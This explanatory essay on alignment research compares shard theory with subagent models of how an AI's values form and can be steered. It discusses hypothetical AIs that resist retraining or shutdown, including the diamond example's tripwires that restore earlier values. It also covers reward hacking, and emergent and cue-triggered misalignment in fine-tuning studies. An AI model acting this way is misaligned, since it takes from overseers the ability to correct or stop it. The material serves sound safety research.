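In Ngo's theory of coalitional agents, an agent's parts can resist merging. Ngo had argued that as AIs become more intelligent, their goals become more systematic, until they want only to fill the universe with some simple structure that is worthless to people. He now thinks an AI's existing goals may prevent this. A system that cares about something has a reason to keep caring, since it would do less to bring that thing about if it stopped.

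But no agent can keep all its goals unchanged while its understanding of the world improves. Ngo's example is a medieval believer whose highest aim is to get their soul into heaven. If they learn that there are no souls and no heaven, they could make their thinking more systematic by giving up the aim or turning it into a wish to avoid torture while alive. To keep the aim unchanged, they would have to base their decisions on increasingly complicated questions about what would be best if heaven existed, which would make their thinking less systematic.

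Ngo makes three assumptions about how an agent deals with this tension, and he has doubts about each. The first is that its goals behave like subagents that understand their situation and try to preserve themselves. Researchers disagree about how much whole AI systems understand their situation, so he admits that attributing such understanding to their parts is more speculative. He finds it plausible for parts as broad as a worldview, but less so for smaller ones.

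His second assumption is that the agent also has a goal of making its goals more systematic, and that bargaining between this goal and the others determines how its goals develop. An obvious objection is that AIs don't control how training changes their networks' connections, but Ngo replies that in the long run they may influence their own training. They might select or write the data, choose what to explore or think about based on which computations will be rewarded, or persuade the people in charge.

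The third assumption is that outside incentives don't dominate the agent's behaviour, though they affect each goal's bargaining strength and how easily the goals can make binding agreements. Such agreements are difficult because nobody enforces them between parts of a mind. A later version of the agent may regard an old promise as a harmful mistake. The earlier version is usually too limited to predict whether its successor will keep the promise, so it can't make its cooperation depend on that prediction.

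Ngo hopes that an argument from symmetry could make such promises hold. If an agent breaks its past self's commitments, it gives its future self no reason to keep the ones it makes now. Agents that trust and honour their other selves would do better overall, so many of them might develop a habit of keeping promises. Ngo says his research has yet to establish this. A version that expects no successor, or whose successor will reason differently, would have little to gain from the habit.

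He adds that old promises can become easier to keep as an agent gains resources. A goal that takes 1 unit to satisfy uses a tenth of the resources of an agent with 10 units, but only a thousandth of those of its successor with 1,000. This holds for goals that a fixed amount can fully satisfy. A promise of a tenth of everything always takes the same share, and the temptation to break it grows with the agent's resources.

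This gives weak values better prospects than the claim about planning shards does. Ngo thinks simple subagents could keep significant influence after others have become highly intelligent, because they secured it earlier, much as a person's childhood goals still affect their adult life. One researcher who discussed shard theory doubted that shards in the brain behave so strategically, and thought a single planning shard, or a merger into one, was more likely to preserve an AI's values. Ngo also cites the economist Robin Hanson's idea that organisations decay when their departments lose clear boundaries. A mind run by a coalition could decay in the same way if it consulted many parts on every decision.

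### An AI that values diamonds

Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, has described in detail how an AI might come to value diamonds and keep valuing them as it becomes more intelligent. He chose diamonds to avoid the complications of human values, so his story counts as a success even though the AI kills everyone. He says many of the details will be wrong, and he does not claim that the AI would maximise diamonds, only that it would make a great many.

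The AI begins by learning to predict text, images and other data, and to imitate people, some of whom are looking for diamonds. It therefore has a concept of a diamond before it receives any reward. Its designers then put it in a robot body, reward it for approaching diamonds, and penalise it for approaching a sapphire, a group of chairs or some other shiny white object. At this stage it doesn't know that it is being trained, so it can't pretend. This training forms a shard that responds to diamonds.

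The tasks become harder, from walking across a room to winning at chess and solving mazes, and each ends beside a diamond. The designers also offer the AI choices. For example, they penalise it for taking two diamonds for certain and reward it for taking a 50 per cent chance of five. The gamble brings 2.5 diamonds on average, so rewarding it strengthens the parts of the diamond shard that count expected diamonds. The diamond shard grows in every task, unlike shards for chess or mazes. The AI also acquires a shard for seeking power and weaker ones for reward and human approval.

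Eventually the AI has to model itself to predict what it will do. Turner compares this to someone who wants pretzels only when a bag is nearby. If they don't know this about themselves, they will wrongly predict that they can walk past the bag and leave the house. An AI with an accurate model of itself can also see that further training might weaken its interest in diamonds. A plan that allows this would lead to fewer diamonds, so the diamond shard bids against it. The AI may then install tripwires that restore an earlier version of itself if its values shift, or limit how strongly the power-seeking shard can be activated in new surroundings.

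The AI's shards still interfere with one another. One shard might make the AI go and look at a nearby diamond and miss the chance to acquire a hundred others, even though it could have acquired the hundred first and looked at the nearby one afterwards. Turner expects the shards, which began as reflexes, to bargain and agree on a consistent way of acting that leaves each better off. He calls this a values handshake, and expects it to produce a stable utility function in which diamonds have a large share.

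Nate Soares doubts almost every stage. He argues that training only on diamonds would never teach the AI to think, and that once the designers add tasks that require thinking, the rewards will also create other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Even the diamond-related goals may concern glitter, cut stones or closeness to diamonds.

In the discussion of *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, Turner replies that his tasks already require thinking, and that such goals could exist alongside a goal about diamonds. But Soares's point weakens the argument from repetition. If all 1,000 tasks end beside a diamond and also require the AI to understand its surroundings, a shard for understanding gets as much practice as the diamond shard.

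Soares's main objection concerns reflection. Someone who could not bring themselves to kill 100,000 people one by one might still drop a nuclear bomb. When they notice this, they could decide to care more about people they can't see, or that their reluctance to kill at close range was excessive. Similarly, someone may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group but feel slightly uneasy about it, and on reflection they may keep the unease and lose the enjoyment. A strong diamond shard could therefore lose to a weaker one, depending on how the AI resolves conflicts between its shards.

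Turner thinks the enjoyment in this example loses specifically because it directly opposes other powerful shards that are active during reflection. A shard for making diamonds and a shard for making staples only compete for materials, so they could trade, and each could get the comets best suited to its product. He concedes that strength in one context isn't enough for a shard to last, and that it has to be active broadly and while the AI reflects.

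Other participants discussed this condition. One expected reflection to favour shards closely tied to the planning machinery, such as those for seeking power or doing science. The other shards might seem like the urge to eat ice cream whenever it is in sight, which few people consider one of their deepest values. Another participant treated reflection as one more context. On that view, the question is how much rewards in a maze activate the diamond shard when the AI is thinking about itself, which an experiment could measure.

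They also argued over a comparison with people. Evolution selected humans for having children, but humans also developed curiosity and many other drives. One participant asked whether anyone expects people to stop having children as they become more intelligent. Another replied that birth rates do fall with education and income, often because people spend their money and time on those other drives, and that a rate below replacement eventually leads to no descendants. Most people in rich countries still want children, so the comparison fully supports neither side. Evolution also acts on genes over generations, while the diamond shard grows through rewards within one system's training.

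The meaning of the goal may change too. Turner asks what happens to an AI's value of being near diamonds when the AI, which thought it was a robot, learns that it is running on servers in several places. The medieval believer faced the same problem. *shard theory alignment requires magic* identifies self-reflection as the step researchers are least ready for, because the right shards would have to form before the AI locks in its values, and nobody knows how to time this.

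### What would tell the models apart

No experiment has yet followed an AI's values as they develop from simple heuristics through reflection, but some recent work is relevant to parts of that process. The Sokoban studies of 2025 show that reinforcement can produce the kind of planner that planning shards would need, but those planners did not have to plan around competing shards.

In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues found that larger language models rank outcomes more consistently. We would expect this if more capable systems merge their values, but the researchers compared different models rather than following one model as it reflected. Anthropic found that unrequested cheating in training also led a model to talk of world domination, which suggests that values can broaden before a system does any reflecting.

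Chance may limit prediction under either model. Chan trained four small networks on identical data to do addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock. The networks differed only in their random starting connections, yet came to rely on different sets of internal frequencies. If the same is true of values, two systems with the same history of rewards could develop different ones.

The robot in Turner's story never stops learning, although he thought that systems that reason in text were a more likely route to general intelligence. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* raises the question of how Chan's list of claims applies to such systems. Their written reasoning would make some tests easier, since researchers can read it, edit out a value and see whether that value returns.

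The table gives the simplest version of each model. Turner's reflective shards, which can strike bargains, would belong partly in both columns.

| Question | If values are circuits | If values are parts that bargain | Evidence for circuits | Evidence for bargaining parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on early training | Early rewards affect what the AI tries next, but enough later training can outweigh them | Early goals keep influence that they secured while they were strong | Two copies that learn the same tasks in opposite orders become alike with further training on both | The copies stay different, and each acts to protect the goal it learned first |
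| Response to reflection | Values that are active during reflection gain, and the rest hardly count | Every part has a say, and merging stops where a part would lose too much | A value trained only in mazes has no effect on the AI's conclusions about its goals | The same value gets a share in those conclusions, even when nothing brings mazes to mind |
| Survival of weak values | They fade as planning shards steer away from whatever activates them | They keep a small, lasting share of influence | A weak preference disappears after long training without its usual cues | It still decides some minor choices, even when stronger goals would gain by overruling it |
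| Resistance to change | The AI resists when an active shard opposes the predicted result | A threatened part tries to prevent the change whatever the AI is doing | Resistance stops when the task no longer activates the threatened value | The AI changes what it explores in unrelated tasks, in ways that protect that value |

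## Steering an AI's values

Developers can influence an AI's values by choosing what it trains on, what earns it reward, and the order in which these come. Shard theory and subagent models suggest different ways to use that influence.

### Choosing what to reinforce

If reward strengthens circuits as *Shard Theory* describes, developers who want to shape an AI's values need to control which computations earn reward, in which contexts, and in what order. For example, the assistant that praised a patient leaflet containing a dangerous dose did so because it had earned reward for honesty only when answering medical questions. Its developers could also reward honest comments on leaflets, essays and business plans, and do so before rewarding tact. The assistant would then already be honest when it started to earn reward for tact, so the reward would strengthen a tactful way of telling the truth.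 If they rewarded tact first and the assistant learned to praise everything, it would seldom make an honest criticism that they could reward.

Shard theorists claim that researchers could learn to predict an AI's final values from its training, then work backwards to training that reliably produces good values. Chan lists this among the theory's most controversial claims. If it is true, the reward need not capture everything developers want. User ratings, for example, reward flattery as well as good advice. But if an assistant gives only good advice while its values are forming, it might come to value good advice and still value it after discovering that flattery also earns high ratings.

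Chan agrees that such a procedure exists in principle but expects it to be very hard to find. He also objects that training selects for whatever scores well. Whenever good advice differs from what wins approval, an assistant that values good advice will score lower than one that values approval, so enough training on approval should produce an assistant that cares about something like approval.

Turner replied that this argument ignores how training works. Many goals would have earned the same rewards so far, including a goal of winning approval until next year and doing something else afterwards, so the rewards alone don't determine that the AI will learn to seek approval. He compared the argument to that of a gunsmith who knows a little about natural selection and concludes that wolves will evolve sniper rifles. A rifle would make a wolf fitter, but no series of mutations would give it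 one.

In a similar example from the same discussion, a game-playing AI could earn a million points through a glitch, but only by performing 300 precise actions in a row. The AI will almost certainly never stumble on this sequence, so reward never strengthens it. This is reassuring if the AI explores by trial and error, but less so if it can read the game's code and work out the actions.

Turner also argued that using a second measure to decide when to stop training would not select strongly for systems that do well on it, because that measure doesn't strengthen any circuits. If developers train 12 copies and keep the best one, their choice carries at most log₂ 12, or about 3.6, bits of information, which is far too little to specify a complex goal.

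Another participant pointed out that programs trained to score well in a video game usually still score well from an unfamiliar starting position, so they might also keep pursuing something close to the reward after training. A defender of shard theory gave a 2 to 5 per cent chance that AIs will mainly pursue a close stand-in for reward, but about a 60 per cent chance that reward will have at least some weight in their decisions. Chan thought that AIs would quite likely, though not inevitably, try to exploit their reward by default. These are guesses, and the participants disagree partly about how thoroughly future systems will explore.

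### Asking for the bad behaviour

The idea that context determines what a system learns is easier to test. In 2025 two groups tested a technique called inoculation prompting, in which developers ask for an unwanted behaviour during training and leave out the request afterwards.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) trained a small language model on answers to programming problems. Each problem included one test that the program had to pass, and every training answer cheated by hard-coding the expected result, a form of reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task). When trained without any special instruction, the model learned to cheat. For the inoculated versions, the researchers added an instruction to every training problem, such as a request for code that would pass the given test and fail on other inputs. They then removed the instruction and checked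 the model's new programs against the visible test and two hidden ones.

The inoculated models cheated less and solved more problems correctly. With two of the four instructions, they did better than the original model, although every answer they had trained on was a cheat. Wichers and colleagues suggest that the models still learned to follow instructions and write valid code. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse, so the improvement did not come merely from changing the wording between training and testing.

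Shard theory has a natural explanation. Training without the instruction to cheat strengthens a link between ordinary programming problems and cheating. When the instruction is included, training instead strengthens a link between being asked to cheat and cheating, and that link stays inactive when nobody asks.

In another paper with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) separated two habits that always occurred together in the training data. They trained GPT-4.1 to answer maths problems in Spanish, all in capital letters. When every training example began with an instruction to speak Spanish, the model later answered other questions in English, still often in capitals. When the instruction asked for capitals instead, the model later answered in Spanish without the capitals.

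The same method worked on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. For example, models trained to write insecure code may express hostility to humans. Tan and colleagues also produced this effect by training models on harmless answers that expressed odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" substantially reduced the general misalignment in all three of their settings, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

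Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the training answers less surprising. In the usual training rule, the push towards the next word of a training answer is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that word. Suppose a model gives the first Spanish word a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.95 with it. The instruction then reduces the push from 0.99 to 0.05, or by about 95 per cent.

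This explanation fits another finding by Wichers and colleagues. In four of the five cases they tested, the instructions that most strongly produced the bad behaviour before training also tended to prevent it best afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. But small changes of wording mattered. An instruction to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct reduced later flattery much more than one to "respond" as if it was.

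Both groups used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate supplied answers and receives no reward. The results therefore support the shard theorists' view of context more directly than their view of reward. Tan and colleagues mention related work on reinforcement learning by Azarbal, Turner and others, who found that a similar change of instructions can make systems less likely to game a badly specified task.

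The training in Anthropic's 2025 study, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, is closer to how companies train their products. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes it as production reinforcement learning, in which the model earned reward for results that a computer could check and wrote out its reasoning before each answer. Learning to reward hack, or cheat to earn reward, can make a model misaligned in other ways, as with the model that talked of world domination. Anthropic's researchers substantially reduced this wider misalignment by changing what the cheating meant, for instance by stating that it was allowed on coding tasks, although the same actions could still earn the same rewards.

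### Traits that wait for a cue

If inoculation ties a behaviour to a request, a similar request should bring the behaviour back. Dubiński and colleagues found that it did, after inoculation and after two simpler treatments.

One simpler treatment is to dilute bad examples with good ones. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which the 20 per cent containing fish were poisonous and the rest were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard test questions. It also behaved well when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A question about making quick money in the maritime industry also produced misaligned answers 4.3 per cent of the time, so the model had learned more than bad recipes.

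In another experiment, GPT-4o trained on 90 per cent insecure code and 10 per cent ordinary conversation gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of standard questions. When the researchers asked it to format its answers as Python code, the figure rose to 25 per cent.

The other simple treatment is to train the model on good examples afterwards. A model trained entirely on insecure code and then on 10,000 good examples gave misaligned answers only 0.41 per cent of the time with the coding format, though this was still about ten times the rate without that format. Later training can therefore weaken a trait greatly, but a test without the right cue would miss what remains.

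Inoculation left stronger traces of the unwanted persona. The researchers trained copies of GPT-4.1 on 90 questions and answers that matched facts about Hitler's life, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the models later gave their name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time when a question used the same format as the 90. To inoculate models, the researchers added an instruction during training to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Seven of the ten inoculated models then called themselves Hitler at most 1 per cent of the time. But restoring the instruction raised the rate to close to 100 per cent, and an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also led the models to call themselves Hitler in many cases.

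These experiments also bear on whether developers can reliably shape an AI's values. The inoculated models had the same training data and differed only in their random seeds. Yet when the researchers told them to be funny in role-play, some never claimed to be Hitler and others claimed it 90 per cent of the time. The amount of bad data also had unpredictable effects. On some questions, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and fell when the share rose further.

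In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which cues bring a trait back. They used the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction to inoculate versions of Qwen2.5 against several kinds of bad advice. On average, the smaller models gave misaligned answers 1.2 per cent of the time with no instruction and 48.1 per cent of the time with the original instruction.

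The researchers then tried many other instructions. For each, they recorded the network's activations just before it began to answer and compared them with its average activations on the inoculated training examples. The more similar the activations, the more misaligned the answers tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.89 in the smaller models and 0.77 in the larger ones. Similarity between the texts of the instructions had weaker correlations, 0.67 and 0.51. When the trait was writing in capitals, the correlation was about 0.9 for activations and slightly negative for text.

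We would expect this if, as in shard theory, the relevant context is the input that reaches a circuit rather than the wording on the screen. Mini and colleagues edited the maze network's activations to see whether its behaviour changed, but Kwon and colleagues did no such test, so the similarity may accompany the trait without causing it.

A subagent theorist could describe the hidden trait as a part that waits for a chance to act. This would differ in practice from the shard description if the part did something to create that chance. To test this, researchers could let the fish model choose the topic of conversation or write instructions for its own next session. If the model mentioned the sea more often than one trained on the same recipes without the poison, the trait would be more than a circuit that responds to fish.

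Training a model on its own answers instead of another model's can reduce the misalignment that an inoculation instruction later triggers. In GPT-4.1, it cut the misalignment triggered by one such instruction from 21.6 to 11.6 per cent, but this kind of training helped less with another model. Developers should also include cues from the training data in safety tests, since models in these studies often passed the standard ones.

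### Changing the bargain inside an AI

If an AI's values are parts that bargain, developers can also try to change the parts' bargaining positions. Ngo suggests that safety measures could do this even if the AI can get around them. A part that shares human values might gain influence because it could easily warn people about the other parts, whether or not it ever did.

The Nash product from the Saturday example shows how. Suppose one part of an AI wants to serve its users and another wants computing power for itself. They must choose one of three plans outright.

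| Plan | Service | Power | Product, no warning possible | Product, warning possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work only for users | 10 | 2 | 20 | 8 |
| Divide the effort | 7 | 6 | 42 | 6 |
| Mostly acquire resources | 3 | 9 | 27 | Service refuses |

If both parts get nothing when they fail to agree, they divide the AI's effort between serving users and gaining power. Suppose instead that the part that wants to serve users can alert the developers, who would then restrict the AI to supervised work. That outcome is worth 6 to the service part and nothing to the power part. The Nash bargaining solution is then for the AI to work only for users, and the service part never alerts the developers.

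The threat works only if the power part can't block the warning and expects the developers to believe it. Developers could make both conditions more likely to hold by giving the AI a reporting channel it can use during any task, and by investigating the reports. Nobody has shown that an AI's parts bargain this way.

The same channel would help if the AI's values were circuits. Any circuit that favours acquiring resources would bid less for a plan when the shared world model predicts that the developers will discover the plan and stop it. But the AI would have to think about the channel while making the plan, whereas a bargaining part would take it into account in advance, even when negotiating over something else.

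### Leaving a gap on purpose

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes changing the structure of an AI's preferences so that the AI has no reason to resist being switched off. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is everything that happens until the AI shuts down. A POST-agent may prefer a productive week to an idle week, but it has no preference between any one-week trajectory and any two-week trajectory.

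Thornley argues that, under some further conditions, such an agent ignores how its actions affect the probability of each length. It works out how well an action would turn out for each possible length, then combines the results using weights that its actions can't change.

Suppose a factory AI will be shut down after either one day or two. If it leaves its off switch alone, it will make 5 units in one day or 10 in two, and the chance of shutdown after one day is 50 per cent. If it spends an hour disabling the switch, it will make only 4 or 9 units, but the chance of shutdown after one day falls to 10 per cent.

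An ordinary maximiser disables the switch because it expects 8.5 units from doing so and 7.5 from leaving the switch alone. With equal weights for the two lengths, the POST-agent scores disabling the switch at 6.5 and leaving it alone at 7.5, because disabling it loses an hour of work and the longer expected life doesn't count in its favour.

Thornley and colleagues proposed training such an agent by giving it a series of similar tasks and reducing the reward for any length it has already chosen often. The agent gets the most reward if it varies the length at random and does as well as it can within each length. They tried this with simple agents in small grid worlds.

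One drawback is that the agent must also ignore probabilities that matter to its work. Suppose one plan makes 1 unit by the first evening and 10 by the second, while another makes 5 and 8. If early shutdown has only a 1 per cent chance, we would want the factory AI to prefer the first plan. With equal weights on the two lengths, it chooses the other, by an average of 6.5 units to 5.5. Designers could give the shorter length less weight, but they would have to do so before knowing how likely each length will be.

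The main objection is that the gaps in the agent's preferences may not last. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, the agent has a reason to fill them, and Thornley's answer depends on the disputed rules for choosing without losses. The inoculation experiments also raise the possibility that an agent rewarded for varying its lifespan in training learned to do so only in tasks that resemble its training. It could be neutral about shutdown in the grid world and still protect itself in a factory, just as the fish model behaved well on a road trip. Testing for this would require situations where shutdown threatens something the agent has learned to value, with as few reminders of the training tasks as possible.

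### Whose preferences should an AI learn?

All these methods assume that developers know which values they want. If they want to give an AI a person's values, and that person is made up of subagents with different values, it isn't clear which subagents the AI should listen to. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, set out several answers in *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* (2018). They are easiest to compare using the example of the program that orders groceries for the person who passes the bakery.

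The program could learn from what the person does, without asking. It would then observe only the result of the contest between the person's parts. After seeing three visits in 20 walks, it might order donuts about once a week, and it would never learn that one part wanted them every day.

The program could also ask the person, which gives them a chance to correct it, but which part of them answers can depend on the question. "Would you like a treat tonight?" and "Are you still trying to eat well?" may get incompatible replies, and if the program earns approval for its orders, it could learn to ask whichever question makes approval easier to get. Kulveit notes that the two options can merge, because a program that never asks anything may still act in ways that provoke a particular part into giving feedback.

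A third possibility is to align the program with the whole system, including the way the parts settle their disputes. The program might then predict that, after enough thought, the person would choose to have a donut every Saturday, and order one. This respects the losing part more than the other options do, but it requires a good model of a process that nobody understands well. It would also copy any unfairness in that process. For example, Eric's oldest protector wins nearly every dispute about refusing favours, so an AI that copied the outcome would keep accepting requests on his behalf.

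The last, less direct option is for developers to aim for a program that tries to do what the person wants and works out for itself what that means. This avoids fixing an answer too early. But the program could take "wants" to mean the person's strongest current craving rather than their considered judgment, and it would still be trying to do what the person wants.

Shard theorists have a more basic worry about learning values from behaviour. If people discount the future because immediate rewards activate more of their shards, the discounting is a side effect of how they decide, and they may not value it. An AI that treats it as a preference will serve them badly. Suppose a savings program estimates from small everyday choices that someone's impatience *k* is 0.02 per day. On Ainslie's curve, 1,000 dollars in a year is then worth about 120 dollars today, so the program would give up the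 1,000 to let the saver spend 121 now, a trade the saver would probably strongly object to.

Behavior can be misleading about an AI's values as well as a person's, as the Sokoban network's apparent preference for short routes showed. The same problem arises in subagent models. If someone plans more work for Saturday only because their fallback has changed, an observer would wrongly infer that they now care more about work.

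Better data can help in some of these cases. The savings program could compare choices about today with choices about next year, ask its owner to choose on a calm morning, and check whether they later regret their spending. But each step treats some choices as better evidence than others, which needs justification. A calm morning activates different shards from a shop window, but not necessarily the ones that matter most.

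### Where the advice conflicts

Both models support training a desired value in many situations, including those where the AI thinks about its own goals. Rewarding honesty in those situations would make an honesty circuit active more widely under the shard model, and would give a subagent that values honesty influence over more of the AI's decisions under the subagent model. Both models also support rewarding an AI for reporting its own bad tendencies. Under the shard model, this strengthens the tendency to report, and under the subagent model, it also gives more bargaining power to whichever subagent would report.

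The two models imply different ways of treating a value that developers don't want an AI to have. Suppose something in an assistant steers it towards flattering people whenever it can. If this is a shard, or circuit, its developers should stop rewarding flattery and reward other behaviour in the same contexts until the circuit fades. If it is a subagent that understands its situation, this treatment gives it good reason to behave well during training and return to flattery later. Guaranteeing it a small outlet, such as writing birthday messages, might persuade it not to flatter people when giving medical advice. But if it is a shard, flattering people in birthday messages would strengthen it, and the flattery may spread to anything that resembles a friendly message.

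Researchers could compare the two treatments by training one copy of a flattering assistant never to flatter and another to flatter only in birthday messages, with the same amount of training on honest medical advice. They could then test both copies on ordinary medical questions and on medical questions from users who mention that it is their birthday. If the second copy flatters more on both kinds of question, the treatment based on the circuit account worked better. If it flatters less, particularly in situations with signs that training is over, then allowing flattery in birthday messages helped.

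The models also lead to different ways of passing human values on to an AI. A shard theorist would look for the experiences that made people kind or honest and try to give an AI training that works in a similar way, without first writing down what people want. This avoids inferring people's values from their behaviour, but the AI may end up with values that nobody chose. A subagent theorist would try to find out what each part of a person wants and how the parts could reach a fair settlement. Under this approach, the grocery program would ask the person at breakfast, outside the bakery and after dinner about donuts, then propose a weekly order that the person would accept on all three occasions.
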